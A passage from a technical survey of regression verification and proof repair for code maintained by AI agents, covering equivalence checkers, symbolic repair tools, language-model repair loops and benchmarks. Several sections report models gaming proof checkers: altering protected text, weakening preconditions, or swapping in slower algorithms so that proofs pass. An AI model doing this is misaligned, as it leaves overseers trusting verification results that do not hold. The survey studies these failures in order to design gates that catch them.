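Another function, `usable_width`, calls `shrink` and reads only the width. The two versions of `shrink` aren't equivalent, so a plain comparison would reject the bug fix. But `usable_width` can't be affected, and a contract that mentions only the width is enough to prove it:

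```
ensures new width == old width - 2
```

Call this contract C. The proof needs two conditions:

1. C allows every output that the old version can produce.
2. For every relevant input, every output that C allows agrees with every output of the new version on the part that matters, here the width.

For a box 10 wide and 6 high, the old version returns 8 by 6, and C allows any height with a width of 8. The new version returns 8 by 4. Both conditions hold for this box because every output C allows has a width of 8, and the new version's output does too.

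The theorem is that if both conditions hold, the old and new versions agree on the part that matters. This follows because the old version's actual output is among the outputs that C allows, by condition 1, and condition 2 covers all of those outputs.

Charalambous and colleagues call the contract one-sided because it describes only the old version. It can be vague about anything the caller doesn't use. A vague contract can't produce a false proof, but one that is too vague about the width causes a false alarm. For example, a contract that requires only that the width not grow would allow a width of 9. The new version's width is 8, so the check would fail.

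This makes it safe to let a language model write the contracts. The model proposes a contract, and the verifier ESBMC checks that the old version satisfies it. If the check fails because the function writes to a location missing from the contract, the model receives the file, line and address of that write and tries again, up to five times. The tool also guards against contracts whose precondition can never hold, since any code satisfies those.

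On 51 small C programs, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-27B each found a usable contract for 36, and Kimi K2.6 found one for 40, usually on the first attempt. Asking the models to strengthen their contracts rarely helped. Of the revised contracts that the tool could compare with the originals, 18 of 20 for Opus, 13 of 15 for Kimi and 14 of 18 for Qwen were equivalent.

Charalambous and colleagues then tested the comparison itself on EqBench-C, a public set of 272 pairs of C programs, 147 labelled equivalent and 125 different. They first ran the tool without contracts, then used contracts on the pairs it couldn't decide.

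| Method | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| With contracts from Claude Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| With contracts from Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| With contracts from Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

The false alarms are pairs that the tool reported as different but the benchmark labels equivalent. Charalambous and colleagues found that nine of the benchmark's labels were wrong, so some of the alarms were correct. In the one missed difference, the two programs agree on every input where the old one halts, so they are equivalent by the tool's own definition.

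The tool can therefore be trusted when it reports that two versions agree, at least on programs like these, but it reaches a verdict on fewer than half the pairs. The contracts also helped less with equivalence than they appear to in the table. With Opus, they led to 35 more verdicts, but 26 were false alarms, and the 9 correct ones all identified differences between versions. To carry a safety property over to a new version, an agent needs proofs that the two versions agree, and the contracts added almost none on this benchmark.

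The property φ is also fixed in the current tool. It covers errors such as invalid memory access, division by zero and arithmetic overflow, so protecting a property like `Inside` would require extending the tool.

### VeriPy and the Django rewrite

Most of this research concerns C. VeriPy, a tool for Python, compares old and new versions of functions from widely used projects. Lwin (2026), in *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components*, states its condition for compatibility as follows:

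for every x, if A_old(x), then A_new(x) and O(old(x)) = O(new(x)).

A(x) means that a version accepts the input x, and O selects the result to compare, which is either the returned value or the kind of exception. The condition does not cover error messages, running time or memory use.

The requirement A_new(x) prevents an agent from passing the check by narrowing the inputs a function accepts. Suppose an agent adds a precondition to `resolve` that the name must not contain `..`. The new version behaves the same as the old one on every name it still accepts, but a caller that passes `ann/../bob.txt` no longer has any guarantee. VeriPy would reject this edit because the old version accepted that name.

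Lwin's main example is a function from the web framework Django that writes a number in base 36, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to z. Django uses it to encode the time in password-reset links. The old version starts from the left. For 1371 it finds the largest power of 36 that fits, which is 36² = 1296, and then divides:

- 1371 = 1 × 1296 + 75, so the first digit is 1;
- 75 = 2 × 36 + 3, so the second digit is 2;
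- the remainder, 3, is the last digit.

The new version starts from the right. It repeatedly divides by 36 and puts each remainder in front of the digits it already has:

- 1371 = 38 × 36 + 3 gives "3";
- 38 = 1 × 36 + 2 gives "23";
- 1 = 0 × 36 + 1 gives "123".

The two loops produce the digits in opposite orders, so there is no simple way to align them. Instead, the proof shows that each version meets the same exact specification. Let D(n) be the correct base-36 text for n. For the new version, the loop invariant says that if r is the number still to be divided and s is the text so far, then

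D(n) = D(r) followed by s, while r is greater than 0,

and D(n) = s when r reaches 0. After the first step above, r is 38 and s is "3", and D(1371) is indeed "12" followed by "3". The old version has different invariants but also ends with D(n). Both versions raise the same exception for negative numbers. They therefore agree on every whole number, and Dafny confirmed this by checking 267 logical obligations without an error.

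This change comes from real code, and the proof covers every input. But the new version still had to be verified. The proof needed new invariants and a new lemma for the new algorithm, as an ordinary proof would. It also needed a specification that determines the output exactly. If the specification had required only that the result contain valid digits, both versions could have met it and still returned different text.

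Lwin applied VeriPy to one function from each of ten projects.

| Project | Did the function's code change? | Verdict | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | yes | compatible | new algorithm for base 36 |
| Black | yes | compatible | the edit removed a redundant check |
| Packaging | yes | counterexample | the new version rejects a name that the old one accepted |
| CPython | no | compatible | |
| Werkzeug | no | compatible | |
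| python-stdnum | no | inconclusive | the contract doesn't determine the exact checksum |
| PyPNG | no | unsupported | the function modifies its input |
| SGLang | no | unsupported | the inputs are records |
| PyTorch | no | unsupported | the inputs are records |
| vLLM | no | unsupported | one input is optional |

The function from Packaging converts Python package names to a standard form. With validation switched on, the old version accepted `foo` followed by a line break, and the new one raises an error. The new version also changes the order of two steps, which alters the output for some names containing the Greek letter sigma. Lwin points out that such differences may be deliberate. Rejecting a stray line break looks like an improvement, but a merge gate that blocked every incompatible edit would have blocked this one.

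VeriPy gave a verdict for all three changed functions but only two of the seven unchanged ones. RVT avoids most of this problem by marking functions with identical text as equivalent before it tries to prove anything. That is a sensible first step for any gate, provided the functions called by the identical code are also equivalent. Lwin later added support for records, and VeriPy then proved the SGLang and PyTorch functions compatible.

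Lwin selected these ten functions and developed VeriPy while working on them, so they are not a random sample. The tool did much worse on changes that weren't used in its development. One search of the projects' histories turned up 19 suitable changes, and none got as far as a proof attempt. For 10 of them, VeriPy couldn't isolate the code that the function depends on. For the other 9, the language model declined to write a specification, mostly because the documentation had too little detail. Later searches produced no proofs of compatibility either.

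### Whether agreement adds up over many edits

A busy team of agents would start from the verified version, v0, and compare each later version (v1, v2 and so on) only with the one before it. Even if every comparison succeeds, whether the latest version still agrees with v0 depends on the definition of agreement.

Conditional equivalence does add up, as long as φ stays the same. Take any input x for which v0(x) satisfies φ. The first comparison gives v1(x) = v0(x). Since the outputs are equal, v1(x) also satisfies φ, so the second comparison applies and gives v2(x) = v1(x). Repeating this for n edits gives

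vn(x) = v0(x) for every x for which v0(x) satisfies φ.

If each edit comes with its own φ, the guarantee shrinks. An agent that wants to change how `resolve` treats spaces will choose a φ that exempts names with spaces, and the next agent will exempt something else. After both edits, the chain protects only the names that neither agent exempted. If each edit exempts 2% of the names users type, then after 50 edits the chain protects about 36% of them (0.98⁵⁰) if the exemptions are independent, and none if they never overlap.

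The same applies to the part of the output that a comparison checks. If one comparison of `shrink` checks only the width and the next checks only the height, the first edit can change the height and the second the width, and both comparisons will still succeed. A chain of one-sided contracts therefore has to compare the same part of the output every time, and that part has to be enough to determine whether φ holds.

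VeriPy's condition adds up too. If v0 accepts x, then v1 accepts it and returns the same result, so v2 does as well.

Partial equivalence is not transitive. Suppose one agent, while working on edit A, introduces a bug that makes the loop run forever whenever it meets a `..`. A second agent fixes the bug by making `..` remove the last component of the path, without checking for the root.

| Version | Result for `../etc/passwd` |
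|---|---|
| v0, the original | `/data/etc/passwd` |
| v1, with the endless loop | none, because it never halts |
| v2, with the loop fixed | `/etc/passwd` |

All three versions agree on names without `..`. When a name contains `..`, v1 never halts, so it has no output to compare with v0's or v2's. Both comparisons therefore succeed, even though v2 writes outside `/data` and v0 never did. In general, a program that never halts is partially equivalent to every other program, so a chain of comparisons that includes one can link any two programs.

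A single comparison with v0 would have been safe. Since v0 always halts, v1 can only return paths that v0 also returns, and those are all inside `/data`. But partial equivalence doesn't show that v1 always halts, so the same argument doesn't work for comparing v2 with v1.

A gate can close this gap by requiring proof that the new version halts wherever the old one does. Godlin and Strichman's second rule and Hawblitzel and colleagues' termination conditions both provide this. Dafny normally requires a proof that every loop and recursive call terminates, so it would have rejected v1. Charalambous and colleagues give a coherent definition of conditional equivalence, but their theorem covers only inputs on which both versions halt, and they leave detecting new endless loops to future work. A gate that relied on their tool would need a separate termination check.

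Another option is to compare every version directly with v0, so that no error can enter through an intermediate comparison. But the comparison gets harder as the differences between v0 and the current version accumulate.

### When an edit is meant to change behaviour

Agents working on a growing program mostly add features, and a new feature is supposed to change what the program does. Regression verification can't carry a property over to behaviour that the old version never had. The clearest case is edit D, where the function `export` has no counterpart in the old program, so someone has to prove from scratch that it never writes outside `/data`.

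A tool could compare only whether the paths that two versions of `resolve` return are inside the root, rather than comparing the paths themselves, but this would still require a new proof. The old version always returns a path inside the root, so the two versions agree on this check exactly when the new version always does too, which is the original theorem about the new version.

The safe version of edit A falls in between, because it changes the result only for names that contain `..`. The old proof still covers all other names in principle, but this saves little work because the same loop handles both kinds of name, and a proof about the loop needs the same two invariants either way.

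Agents can reuse more of the old proof if they keep new behaviour separate. Godlin and Strichman suggest this for features that a programmer switches on with a flag. The agent could give `resolve` a third input, `honour_dots`, and prove that the function behaves exactly as before when `honour_dots` is off. Every caller that leaves it off keeps the old guarantee, and only the new branch needs a new proof. However, each feature adds a branch, which makes the code more complex.

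A merge gate could try the old proof first, then an equivalence check, and require a new proof only if both fail. A false alarm from the equivalence check would then delay a good edit but not block it. For edits that do change behaviour, the old proof may still be a useful starting point, and Lwin also tested whether agents do better when they can see it.

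## Proof repair: deriving a new proof from the old one

Proof repair means changing a broken proof so that it checks again after the code, a definition or a library has changed. The alternative is to discard the proof and search for a new one. Suppose an agent makes the safe version of edit A, in which `resolve` follows `..` but does not go above the root. The proof still needs its old invariant, plus a second one, that `path` never contains `..`. An agent that repairs the old proof has to find only the second invariant, while one that starts from scratch has to find both.

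*Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) calls repair "change-aware" automation because it uses the difference between the old and new versions as well as the old proof. The old proof is a reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original, as long as most of its argument still holds after the change. A well-known 1977 critique of verification had claimed that there was no reason to expect this.

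Until recently, repair tools were symbolic, meaning they analysed code and proofs by fixed rules, without a language model. iCoq, PUMPKIN PATCH, PUMPKIN Pi and Sisyphus all work with Rocq (formerly Coq), and each handles a different part of proof repair.

### Choosing which proofs to recheck

The first step in proof repair is to find which proofs the edit broke. Rocq's standard tools track dependencies between files, so a change to one lemma can force a recheck of every file that imports the one containing it. iCoq tracks dependencies between individual definitions, statements and proofs, much like Dafny's dependency checksums. A proof normally depends on the statements of other lemmas, not their proofs, so an agent can rewrite the proof of one lemma without forcing a recheck of the lemmas that use it.

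In *ICOQ*, Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric replayed 24 revisions of Verdi, a project of more than 50,000 lines for verifying distributed systems. Checking every revision in full took about nine hours, while iCoq took 56 minutes. On two other large projects, iCoq was about three times as fast as a full check.

iCoq's time savings on Verdi varied widely between revisions. It had to check everything in the first revision. Of the later revisions, 16 affected no proofs, six affected 17 proofs in total, and one affected 1,693 of 2,697 proofs. iCoq saved only 13% of the time on that revision. Changes to central definitions were rare in this history but caused nearly all of the rechecking.

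iCoq never alters a proof, so it can't introduce a wrong one. The risk is that it skips a proof that the edit broke. Celik and colleagues give no formal guarantee against this, and they name one gap: if someone edits a custom tactic, iCoq doesn't recheck the proofs that call it.

### Learning a patch from one repaired proof

One change often breaks many proofs in the same way. Ringer describes a case in which a developer changed a definition in Rocq's standard library and broke proofs in other people's projects. The developer knew of a lemma relating the old definition to the new one, but the people with broken proofs didn't. PUMPKIN PATCH aims to extract this kind of knowledge. Someone repairs one proof by hand, and the tool compares the old and repaired versions to find a patch for the others.

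Ringer's example is a theorem about whole numbers that assumes n ≤ m and m ≤ p. The old version concludes n ≤ p + 1, and the new version concludes n ≤ p. The new theorem is stronger, but a proof step that applied the old one to the goal n ≤ p + 1 now fails because the new conclusion doesn't match the goal.

The commands in the two proofs are identical, so comparing them reveals nothing. PUMPKIN PATCH therefore compares the proof terms, the detailed low-level proofs that Rocq builds from the commands and passes to its kernel. Both proofs use induction and begin with the case p = m. There, the old term turns n ≤ m into n ≤ m + 1, while the new term stops at n ≤ m. The difference is a small proof that

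n ≤ m implies n ≤ m + 1.

The tool generalises this from m to any number and then applies it to p, which gives the patch

n ≤ p implies n ≤ p + 1.

Each broken proof can now apply the patch first and the new theorem second.

Rocq checks every patch, so a patch can be useless but not unsound. The prototype handles only changes that keep the number and order of a theorem's assumptions the same, and it needs one repaired proof to learn from. *Adapting Proof Automation to Adapt Proofs* (Ringer, 2018) reports tests of the prototype on real Rocq code, including an update to the standard library. The tests used changes that people had already dealt with, so they are evidence that the tool could have saved work.

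### Carrying proofs over to a new data type

PUMPKIN Pi repairs proofs after a change to a data type, provided that the old and new types hold the same information. Formally, types A and B are equivalent if there are functions f from A to B and g from B to A such that

g(f(a)) = a for every a in A, and f(g(b)) = b for every b in B.

Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, illustrate this with lists. In Rocq, a list is either empty (`nil`) or an element in front of another list (`cons`). These two ways of building a list are its constructors. Suppose that someone swaps their order in the definition:

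```
old:  list = nil | cons(element, list)
new:  list = cons(element, list) | nil
```

Lists behave exactly as before, but proofs about them break. One theorem in the standard library concerns joining two lists and reversing the result:

reverse(x joined to y) = reverse(y) joined to reverse(x).

The old proof uses induction and handles the empty list first. After the list constructors are swapped, Rocq presents the `cons` case first, and the commands written for the empty list fail on it. Trying different orders for the commands is impractical because six lines already allow 720 orders, and the names that the script gives to the element and the rest of the list must also move.

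PUMPKIN Pi repairs the proof term in three steps. Let p be the proof for the empty list and q the proof for a list with an element in front.

1. The old term is old_induction(p, q). The tool rewrites it in a neutral form, induction(p, q), in which case 0 always means the empty list and case 1 always means an added element.
2. It replaces the old list type with the new one. The neutral form stays the same, but its case 0 now refers to the second constructor of the new type.
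3. It simplifies the result to new_induction(q, p). The cases are in the new order, and the old type has disappeared.

The tool also makes the same replacement in p and q and in the functions that join and reverse lists. It then turns the term back into commands that people can read and edit. These commands sometimes need correcting, but the repaired term is usable even when they fail. Ringer and colleagues repaired the standard library's whole list module with one command, and the tool found and proved the equivalence by itself.

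Rocq checks the repaired terms, so nobody has to trust PUMPKIN Pi to produce valid proofs. But PUMPKIN Pi rewrites functions and theorem statements along with the proofs, and Rocq doesn't check whether the equivalence it used was the intended one. Suppose an agent replaces a type that has the values `ReadOnly` and `Writable` with a boolean. Pairing `Writable` with true is a valid equivalence, and so is pairing it with false. If the tool uses one pairing and programmers later assume the other, Rocq still accepts every repaired proof. A person or a written rule has to specify the pairing.

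The tool saved time on some changes but not on others. An engineer at Galois used it while verifying part of a TLS implementation, in a codebase of tens of thousands of lines. Some proofs about fixed-length lists took hours with the tool, after Ringer and colleagues had struggled with them by hand for days. But when a type gained an extra constructor, the tool saved no time over an engineer's manual repair.

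Many changes also lose information, so the old and new types aren't equivalent. If the file-saving program stored resolved paths as lists of components instead of text, `/data/bob.txt` and `/data/ann/../bob.txt` would become the same list, and no function could recover the original text. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends the method to types in which different values may count as equal, which might cover this case.

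### Reusing old invariants in new code

None of these tools repairs a proof after a programmer has rewritten the body of a function, which is probably the most common kind of change. *Mostly Automated Proof Repair for Verified Libraries* (Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey, 2023) presents Sisyphus, a tool that does this for library functions written in OCaml. It takes as input the old function, its specification and proof, and a new version of the function that should meet the same specification.

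The hard part is finding invariants for the new loops. Sisyphus runs both versions on the same random inputs and matches the places where their variables hold similar values. It takes the invariant from the matching place in the old proof, replaces parts of it with blanks, and fills the blanks in many ways. Most of the candidates are wrong, so it tests them on actual runs before it tries to prove any.

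One of the functions turns a sequence into an array. The old version fills the array from the front. The new version starts with an array of copies of the last element and fills it from the back. Here are two candidate invariants for the new version, tested on the sequence 1, 2, 3.

| Moment | Array | "Unfilled slots hold 3, and the rest match the input" | "All elements are equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
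| Start | 3, 3, 3 | holds | holds |
| After placing 2 | 3, 2, 3 | holds | fails |
| After placing 1 | 1, 2, 3 | holds | fails |

The tests eliminate the second candidate and leave the first, which Sisyphus can put into the new proof. This function had about 6 × 10¹¹ possible combinations of candidates, but Sisyphus tested the parts of each invariant separately and finished in 58 seconds. It could prove only two of the five facts the new proof still needed, and a person took 17 minutes to prove the other three.

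Gopinathan and colleagues tried Sisyphus on 14 functions. For eight of them, both the old and new versions came from the history of real OCaml libraries. Sisyphus found a correct invariant every time, usually in under two minutes. It then automatically proved 23 of the 46 remaining facts and left the rest to a person, who needed at most 18 minutes per function. The original proofs had taken between five minutes and three hours each, not counting the time to write the specifications.

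Rocq checks the finished proof, but only after someone has filled those gaps. Sisyphus also fails completely when the new invariant needs an idea that the old proof doesn't contain. For example, it can't handle a version that fills the array in batches, because the new proof has to describe how a list of lists becomes a single list. A similar tool might handle the safe version of edit A, because the missing invariant is that `path` contains no `..`, and the contract of `resolve` already requires the same of the root.

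### Sending the error back to a language model

A language model can attempt any repair that someone can express as text. The usual method is a loop:

1. The checker rejects a proof and returns an error message.
2. The model receives the statement, the failed proof and the message, and proposes a new proof.
3. The checker tries the new proof. If it fails, the loop repeats until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

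After the safe version of edit A, the verifier reports that the loop may not preserve `Inside(root, path)`. A model given this message and the code can propose the second invariant, and the verifier checks whether it is enough. A bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof, as long as the model can change only the proof.

*Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023), a system for Isabelle, was the first to use language models in this loop. It uses one model to write whole proofs and another to repair failed ones. Each of the repair model's training examples combines a failed attempt by the first model, the resulting error message, and a correct human proof. On a set of 6,336 theorems, 16 proof attempts per theorem proved 34.8%. Eight attempts, each followed by one repair, took about the same compute and proved 36.3%. Without the error message, repair did no better than extra fresh attempts.

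Showing the model nearby text helped much more than showing it errors. When it received the lines before the theorem in its file, including other proofs, it proved 40.9% of the theorems within 16 attempts each. First and Ringer inspected five of the theorems that the model could prove only with this text, and in three of them it had copied and adapted a nearby proof. Baldur repaired only its own failed attempts, so it never had a proof that used to work. But this result suggests that an old proof would help a model, since it is usually closer to the needed proof than a nearby proof is.

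Later systems send the model more than the error. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) describes a repair agent for Verus that also receives grammar rules and examples of repairs, because models have had little public Verus code to learn from. Like Baldur, it corrects proofs that a model has just written. Repeating the repair loop also seems to help. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 12 failed Isabelle proofs, three times each. A single attempt succeeded in 22 of 36 runs, and the best repeated loop succeeded in 32. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

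### Results on real changes

*APE-Bench* (Xin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the history of Mathlib, a Lean mathematics library with millions of lines of code. It turns each change that people made into a written instruction, such as to automate an old proof and add three related theorems. The agent then edits the version of the file from before the change. Lean must accept the result, and three language-model judges vote on whether it follows the instruction without needless changes.

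The current version has 100 tasks from one week in January 2026. Each agent could spend up to $3 per task.

| Model | APE-Bench tasks completed | Single Mathlib theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 94% |

The second column comes from a separate benchmark, where the agents only had to prove a given statement. Maintaining a library was much harder for the same models. Flash did best partly because it is cheap, so its budget covered more attempts. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these percentages probably understate what agents can do now.

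How an agent received errors also mattered. Xin and colleagues' own agent software ran Lean automatically after every edit and immediately returned the errors. With the same models, it completed 15 to 23 percentage points more tasks than Claude Code and Codex, which had to call Lean separately. Those two systems also had longer prompts, which used more of the budget.

Many APE-Bench tasks add new theorems rather than fix broken proofs, so the benchmark doesn't isolate repair. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), which concerns a verified garbage collector written in C, is a closer match. The original proof didn't cover programs that modify existing objects. Modifying an object can make it point to a younger one, which broke the collector's old invariant. OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proofs and the formal model for a new version that tracks these pointers. seL4's reply capabilities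 took so much work because they also changed an invariant, so it is encouraging that an agent could help here. But this is only one project, and it doesn't show how often agents would succeed with other changes.

### How the two approaches compare

Symbolic tools are more predictable than language models, which may repair a proof on one run and fail on the next. Given a suitable equivalence, PUMPKIN Pi applies the same transformation every time, and its users can usually tell in advance whether it can handle a change. Sisyphus is less predictable because it searches for the new invariant, though it works only if the parts of that invariant are already in the old proof or the code.

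Models handle a much wider range of changes than symbolic tools do. They can invent a lemma that the old proof lacked, or deal with an edit that alters a data type and a loop at once. A symbolic tool works in one prover and covers the kinds of change its developers planned for. It also needs maintenance. Sisyphus has about 19,000 lines of code, while iCoq targets Coq 8.5 and PUMPKIN Pi targets Coq 8.8, both now old versions.

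Once a symbolic tool exists, running it costs almost nothing. Models cost more per repair, but still little compared with an engineer's time. With a limit of $3 per task and a success rate of 47%, Flash cost at most about $6.40 per completed task on APE-Bench. If seven proofs broke each day at a merge gate, one attempt at each would cost at most $21 a day. The median APE-Bench task changed 37.5 lines, so this estimate applies to modest edits, not to changes on the scale of reply capabilities.

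A gate can combine symbolic tools and models by starting with the method that needs the least compute. It would select the affected proofs as iCoq does, then try simple mechanical edits. One such edit, inserting a helper's name, fixed most of the broken proofs Mandiga and Li tried it on. For proofs that were still broken, the gate would use a symbolic tool if one fit the change and call a model otherwise.

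### Why nobody should repair the proof after edit A

The original, unsafe edit A makes the theorem about `resolve` false, so no valid proof exists, and the right outcome is to reject the code.

Sisyphus can't reliably detect this situation, because it assumes that the new code meets the specification. If its random inputs included a name that resolves to a path above the root, the tests would eliminate the invariant `Inside(root, path)` and the repair would fail. Otherwise the invariant would survive, and Sisyphus would leave a person with a claim that nobody can prove. Rocq lets an author mark such a claim as admitted and continue without proving it, so a gate must reject any proof that contains an admitted step.

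When a language model repairs the proof, the danger is that the loop stops only when the checker accepts something. The checker reports the same error after the unsafe edit A as after the safe edit, but after edit A no change to the proof can fix it. If the model may edit the whole file, it can still get the checker to accept the file by adding a precondition that names contain no `..`, or by weakening `Inside` as in edit C. Baldur's checker discards proofs that contain `sorry` or `oops`, two Isabelle keywords that skip a proof, but that rule wouldn't catch either change.

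Woodcock and colleagues measured how often models change text that they should leave alone. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results in their experiment, but a second, independent checker found that six of these had altered protected text, which is the worst kind of repair. All six came from repeated loops in which the model could edit the complete file. When the model could replace only the body of the proof, it never altered protected text and succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, only slightly fewer than the 31 for the matching set-up without the restriction.

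With this restriction, a model that tries to repair the proof after edit A will run out of budget, which doesn't by itself show that the code is wrong. Suppose 4 of 100 failed proofs come from real defects, as in the earlier estimate for unstable queries. If the model repairs 80% of the other 96, about 19 harmless failures remain alongside the 4 defects, so only about 17% of the unrepaired proofs come from real defects.

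The gate should therefore look for a counterexample while the model looks for a proof. A few hundred random names containing `..` would very likely include one that leads outside `/data`. The gate can then stop the repair, reject the change and send that name to the agent that wrote the code.

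## Agents that maintain code and proofs together

Proof repair normally starts after somebody else has changed the program, but a coding agent could change the code and repair the proof in one session. To make the safe version of edit A, it would rewrite the loop in `resolve`, add the second invariant and run the verifier.

To keep a property proved through a stream of edits, agents must be able to update verified code. For example, an agent would take a verified `resolve`, change what it does and bring the proof up to date. This ability is separate from proving that the existing `resolve` is safe while nobody changes the code, and from building `resolve` and its proof together given only the contract. Most published results are about proving and building.

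### Proving things about fixed code

In *Agentic Proof Automation*, Xu and Odersky (2026) describe how agents wrote most of a 14,000-line Lean development about a type system. The type system tracks which resources, such as a file or the console, each piece of code may use, and the main theorem is that running code uses no others. People supplied the definitions and most of the theorem statements, and agents running on models from late 2025 filled in the proofs. The agents' only special tool compiled a Lean file and displayed each error beside the lines that caused it.

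Xu and Odersky divided the record of 58 sessions into 189 tasks.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed | Needed human help | Lean checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | 51 | 41 | 20% | 8.3 |
| Fix proofs that a person's change broke | 48 | 43 | 8% | 4.9 |
| Change definitions and proofs as instructed | 35 | 28 | 23% | 6.6 |
| State and prove a property described in words | 23 | 20 | 35% | 8.3 |
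| Answer a question | 21 | 21 | 0% | 0.3 |
| Do a routine chore | 11 | 11 | 9% | 2.1 |

The agents completed 164 tasks, or 87%, including some that a person helped to finish. People intervened in 16% of all tasks, so the agents completed at least 70% by themselves. The 87% also includes questions and chores, which need no proofs. Without these, the completion rate falls to 84%.

Agents did best at fixing broken proofs. Xu and Odersky attribute this to the old proof, which shows the agent the intended approach and often needs only local fixes. They may be right, but the tasks in different rows were not equally hard, and no agent attempted the same repair without the old proof. When agents had to change definitions and proofs together, which is closer to what a maintenance agent would do, they completed fewer tasks and needed help almost three times as often.

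When a change makes a property false, a good agent reports it. In one repair, a researcher had added operations that read and write memory cells, which broke proofs in many places. The agent fixed ten problems in 14 minutes, then reported that one theorem was impossible to prove. The new rules let a program read any memory cell, including cells outside the set of resources it was allowed to use. The researcher agreed and told the agent to correct the rules. An agent that treated edit A the same way would report that `..` can lead above the root, and would leave the proof unchanged.

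The people who ran the project reported its results and judged which tasks had succeeded. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled comparison, but for code that stays fixed. Agents were given 280 lemmas about C programs, 80 of them about code from the Linux kernel. An earlier system, AutoRocq, restricts which tools the model can use at each step, while ProofCoder lets the model choose when to look up a definition or inspect an earlier state of the proof, and how much of a failed attempt to keep. In its best set-up, ProofCoder proved 60% of the lemmas, compared with 47% for AutoRocq, at about half the cost. Nobody has a full set of reference proofs, so some of the lemmas may be false, and 60% could be closer to the highest possible score than it appears.

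### Building code and proof together

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software repositories that the team translated into Lean from Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq. Together the repositories have 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. In one mode the agent receives the code and writes only the proofs, and in the other it writes both. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification within 90 minutes.

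| Agent | Solved with the code supplied | Solved when the agent writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 25 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

AI companies have since released stronger models, so agents would probably solve more of these repositories today. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved 87% of all the specifications when it wrote the code. When it failed to solve a repository, it was usually because a cluster of specifications depended on the same missing invariant, and more attempts at the individual proofs didn't help. Of its 16 unsolved repositories, 9 still had more than ten unproved specifications.

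Letting agents choose the code helped in some cases and hurt in others. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. With the replacements, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 with the supplied algorithms. A merge gate that checked only proofs would accept such a replacement, and users would notice only that the program was slower. In 17 cases, an agent solved a repository with the supplied code but failed when it had to write its own, and in 13 cases the reverse happened.

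Agents typically settled on their code in the first half of the session and spent the rest on proofs. When a proof got stuck, they kept working on the proof and rarely went back to change the code. That habit could be expensive in maintenance, because rewriting an edit is sometimes much easier than proving it. Take edit A again. An agent could leave `resolve` exactly as it is and handle `..` in a new function that runs first:

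```
method resolve_dots(root, name) returns (path)
  requires root is an absolute path without ".."
  ensures  Inside(root, path)
{
  simple := simplify(name);
  path := resolve(root, simple);
}
```

Here `simplify` turns `ann/../bob.txt` into `bob.txt`, and nobody has to prove it correct. The theorem about `resolve` covers every name, so it covers whatever `simplify` returns. If a bug in `simplify` let `../etc/passwd` through unchanged, `resolve` would still skip the `..` and return `/data/etc/passwd`. This version doesn't need the loop's two new branches or the second invariant.

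Vero has no tasks in which an agent changes a finished repository. Ye and colleagues leave that for future work.

The most impressive accounts of building code with proofs come from people who develop or promote the tools. The developers of F\* report that their agent-written garbage collector can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0, and that their TLS implementation exchanges data with OpenSSL, a standard library for encrypted connections. Both programs work, but they are finished products that the developers chose to present. In their overview, the developers don't report how often agents failed or how the proofs fared when the code later changed. They also warn that agents can write more than people can review.

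### A change that made the invariant false

The evidence on updating proofs comes mostly from individual projects. One is CertiGC, a verified garbage collector whose proofs Codex helped repair. It is a useful case because the old proof could not be kept in any form.

A garbage collector frees the memory taken up by objects that a program no longer uses. Most objects become useless soon after creation, so CertiGC sorts objects by age and usually examines only the young ones. It copies those still in use and frees the rest. This is safe only if the collector finds every pointer to a young object. In the original version, programs could not modify an object after creating it, so an old object could never point to a younger one, and the proof relied on this invariant.

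Now suppose that a program changes an old object x so that it points to a young object y. A collector that looks only at young objects won't see the pointer in x, and may free y while the program still needs it. The new C code therefore keeps a list of the places where old objects point to younger ones, and the collector also starts its search from those places. The invariant changes accordingly:

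- old: no object points to a younger object;
- new: every pointer from an object to a younger object is on the list.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* describes how people and agents divided this work. A researcher had designed the extension and verified parts of it by March 2026, and Codex took over the unfinished proofs on 22 April. During the repair, Codex proposed the new invariant and wrote its formal definition, and the researcher decided that it was the right one. Codex could add lemmas freely, but it had to discuss any change to a definition with the researcher, and it could add a precondition only with evidence that the C program needed one. A precondition that ruled out pointers from old objects to young ones, for example, would have made the proofs much easier to complete but useless.

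Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit showed that the specification of the C code still had the old invariant as a precondition, left over from the original, human-written proof. The new proof therefore covered the collector only for programs that never did what the extension was meant to allow. Codex and the researcher replaced the precondition with the new invariant and cleaned up the proofs, and the project merged the result on 3 May.

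Codex worked under close supervision, receiving 415 prompts in 59.3 active hours over those twelve days, or roughly one every nine minutes. The proof work for seL4's reply capabilities took far longer, but the two changes are too different to calculate a speed-up from them, and the person who worked on CertiGC had already done much of the design. The case covers one change, and the agent worked on the proofs and their specifications.

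### Twenty-six versions of a kernel

The verification of the xv6 kernel covers a much longer sequence of updates. In 102 days, two MIT researchers and their Claude Code agents moved the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports what the updates required.

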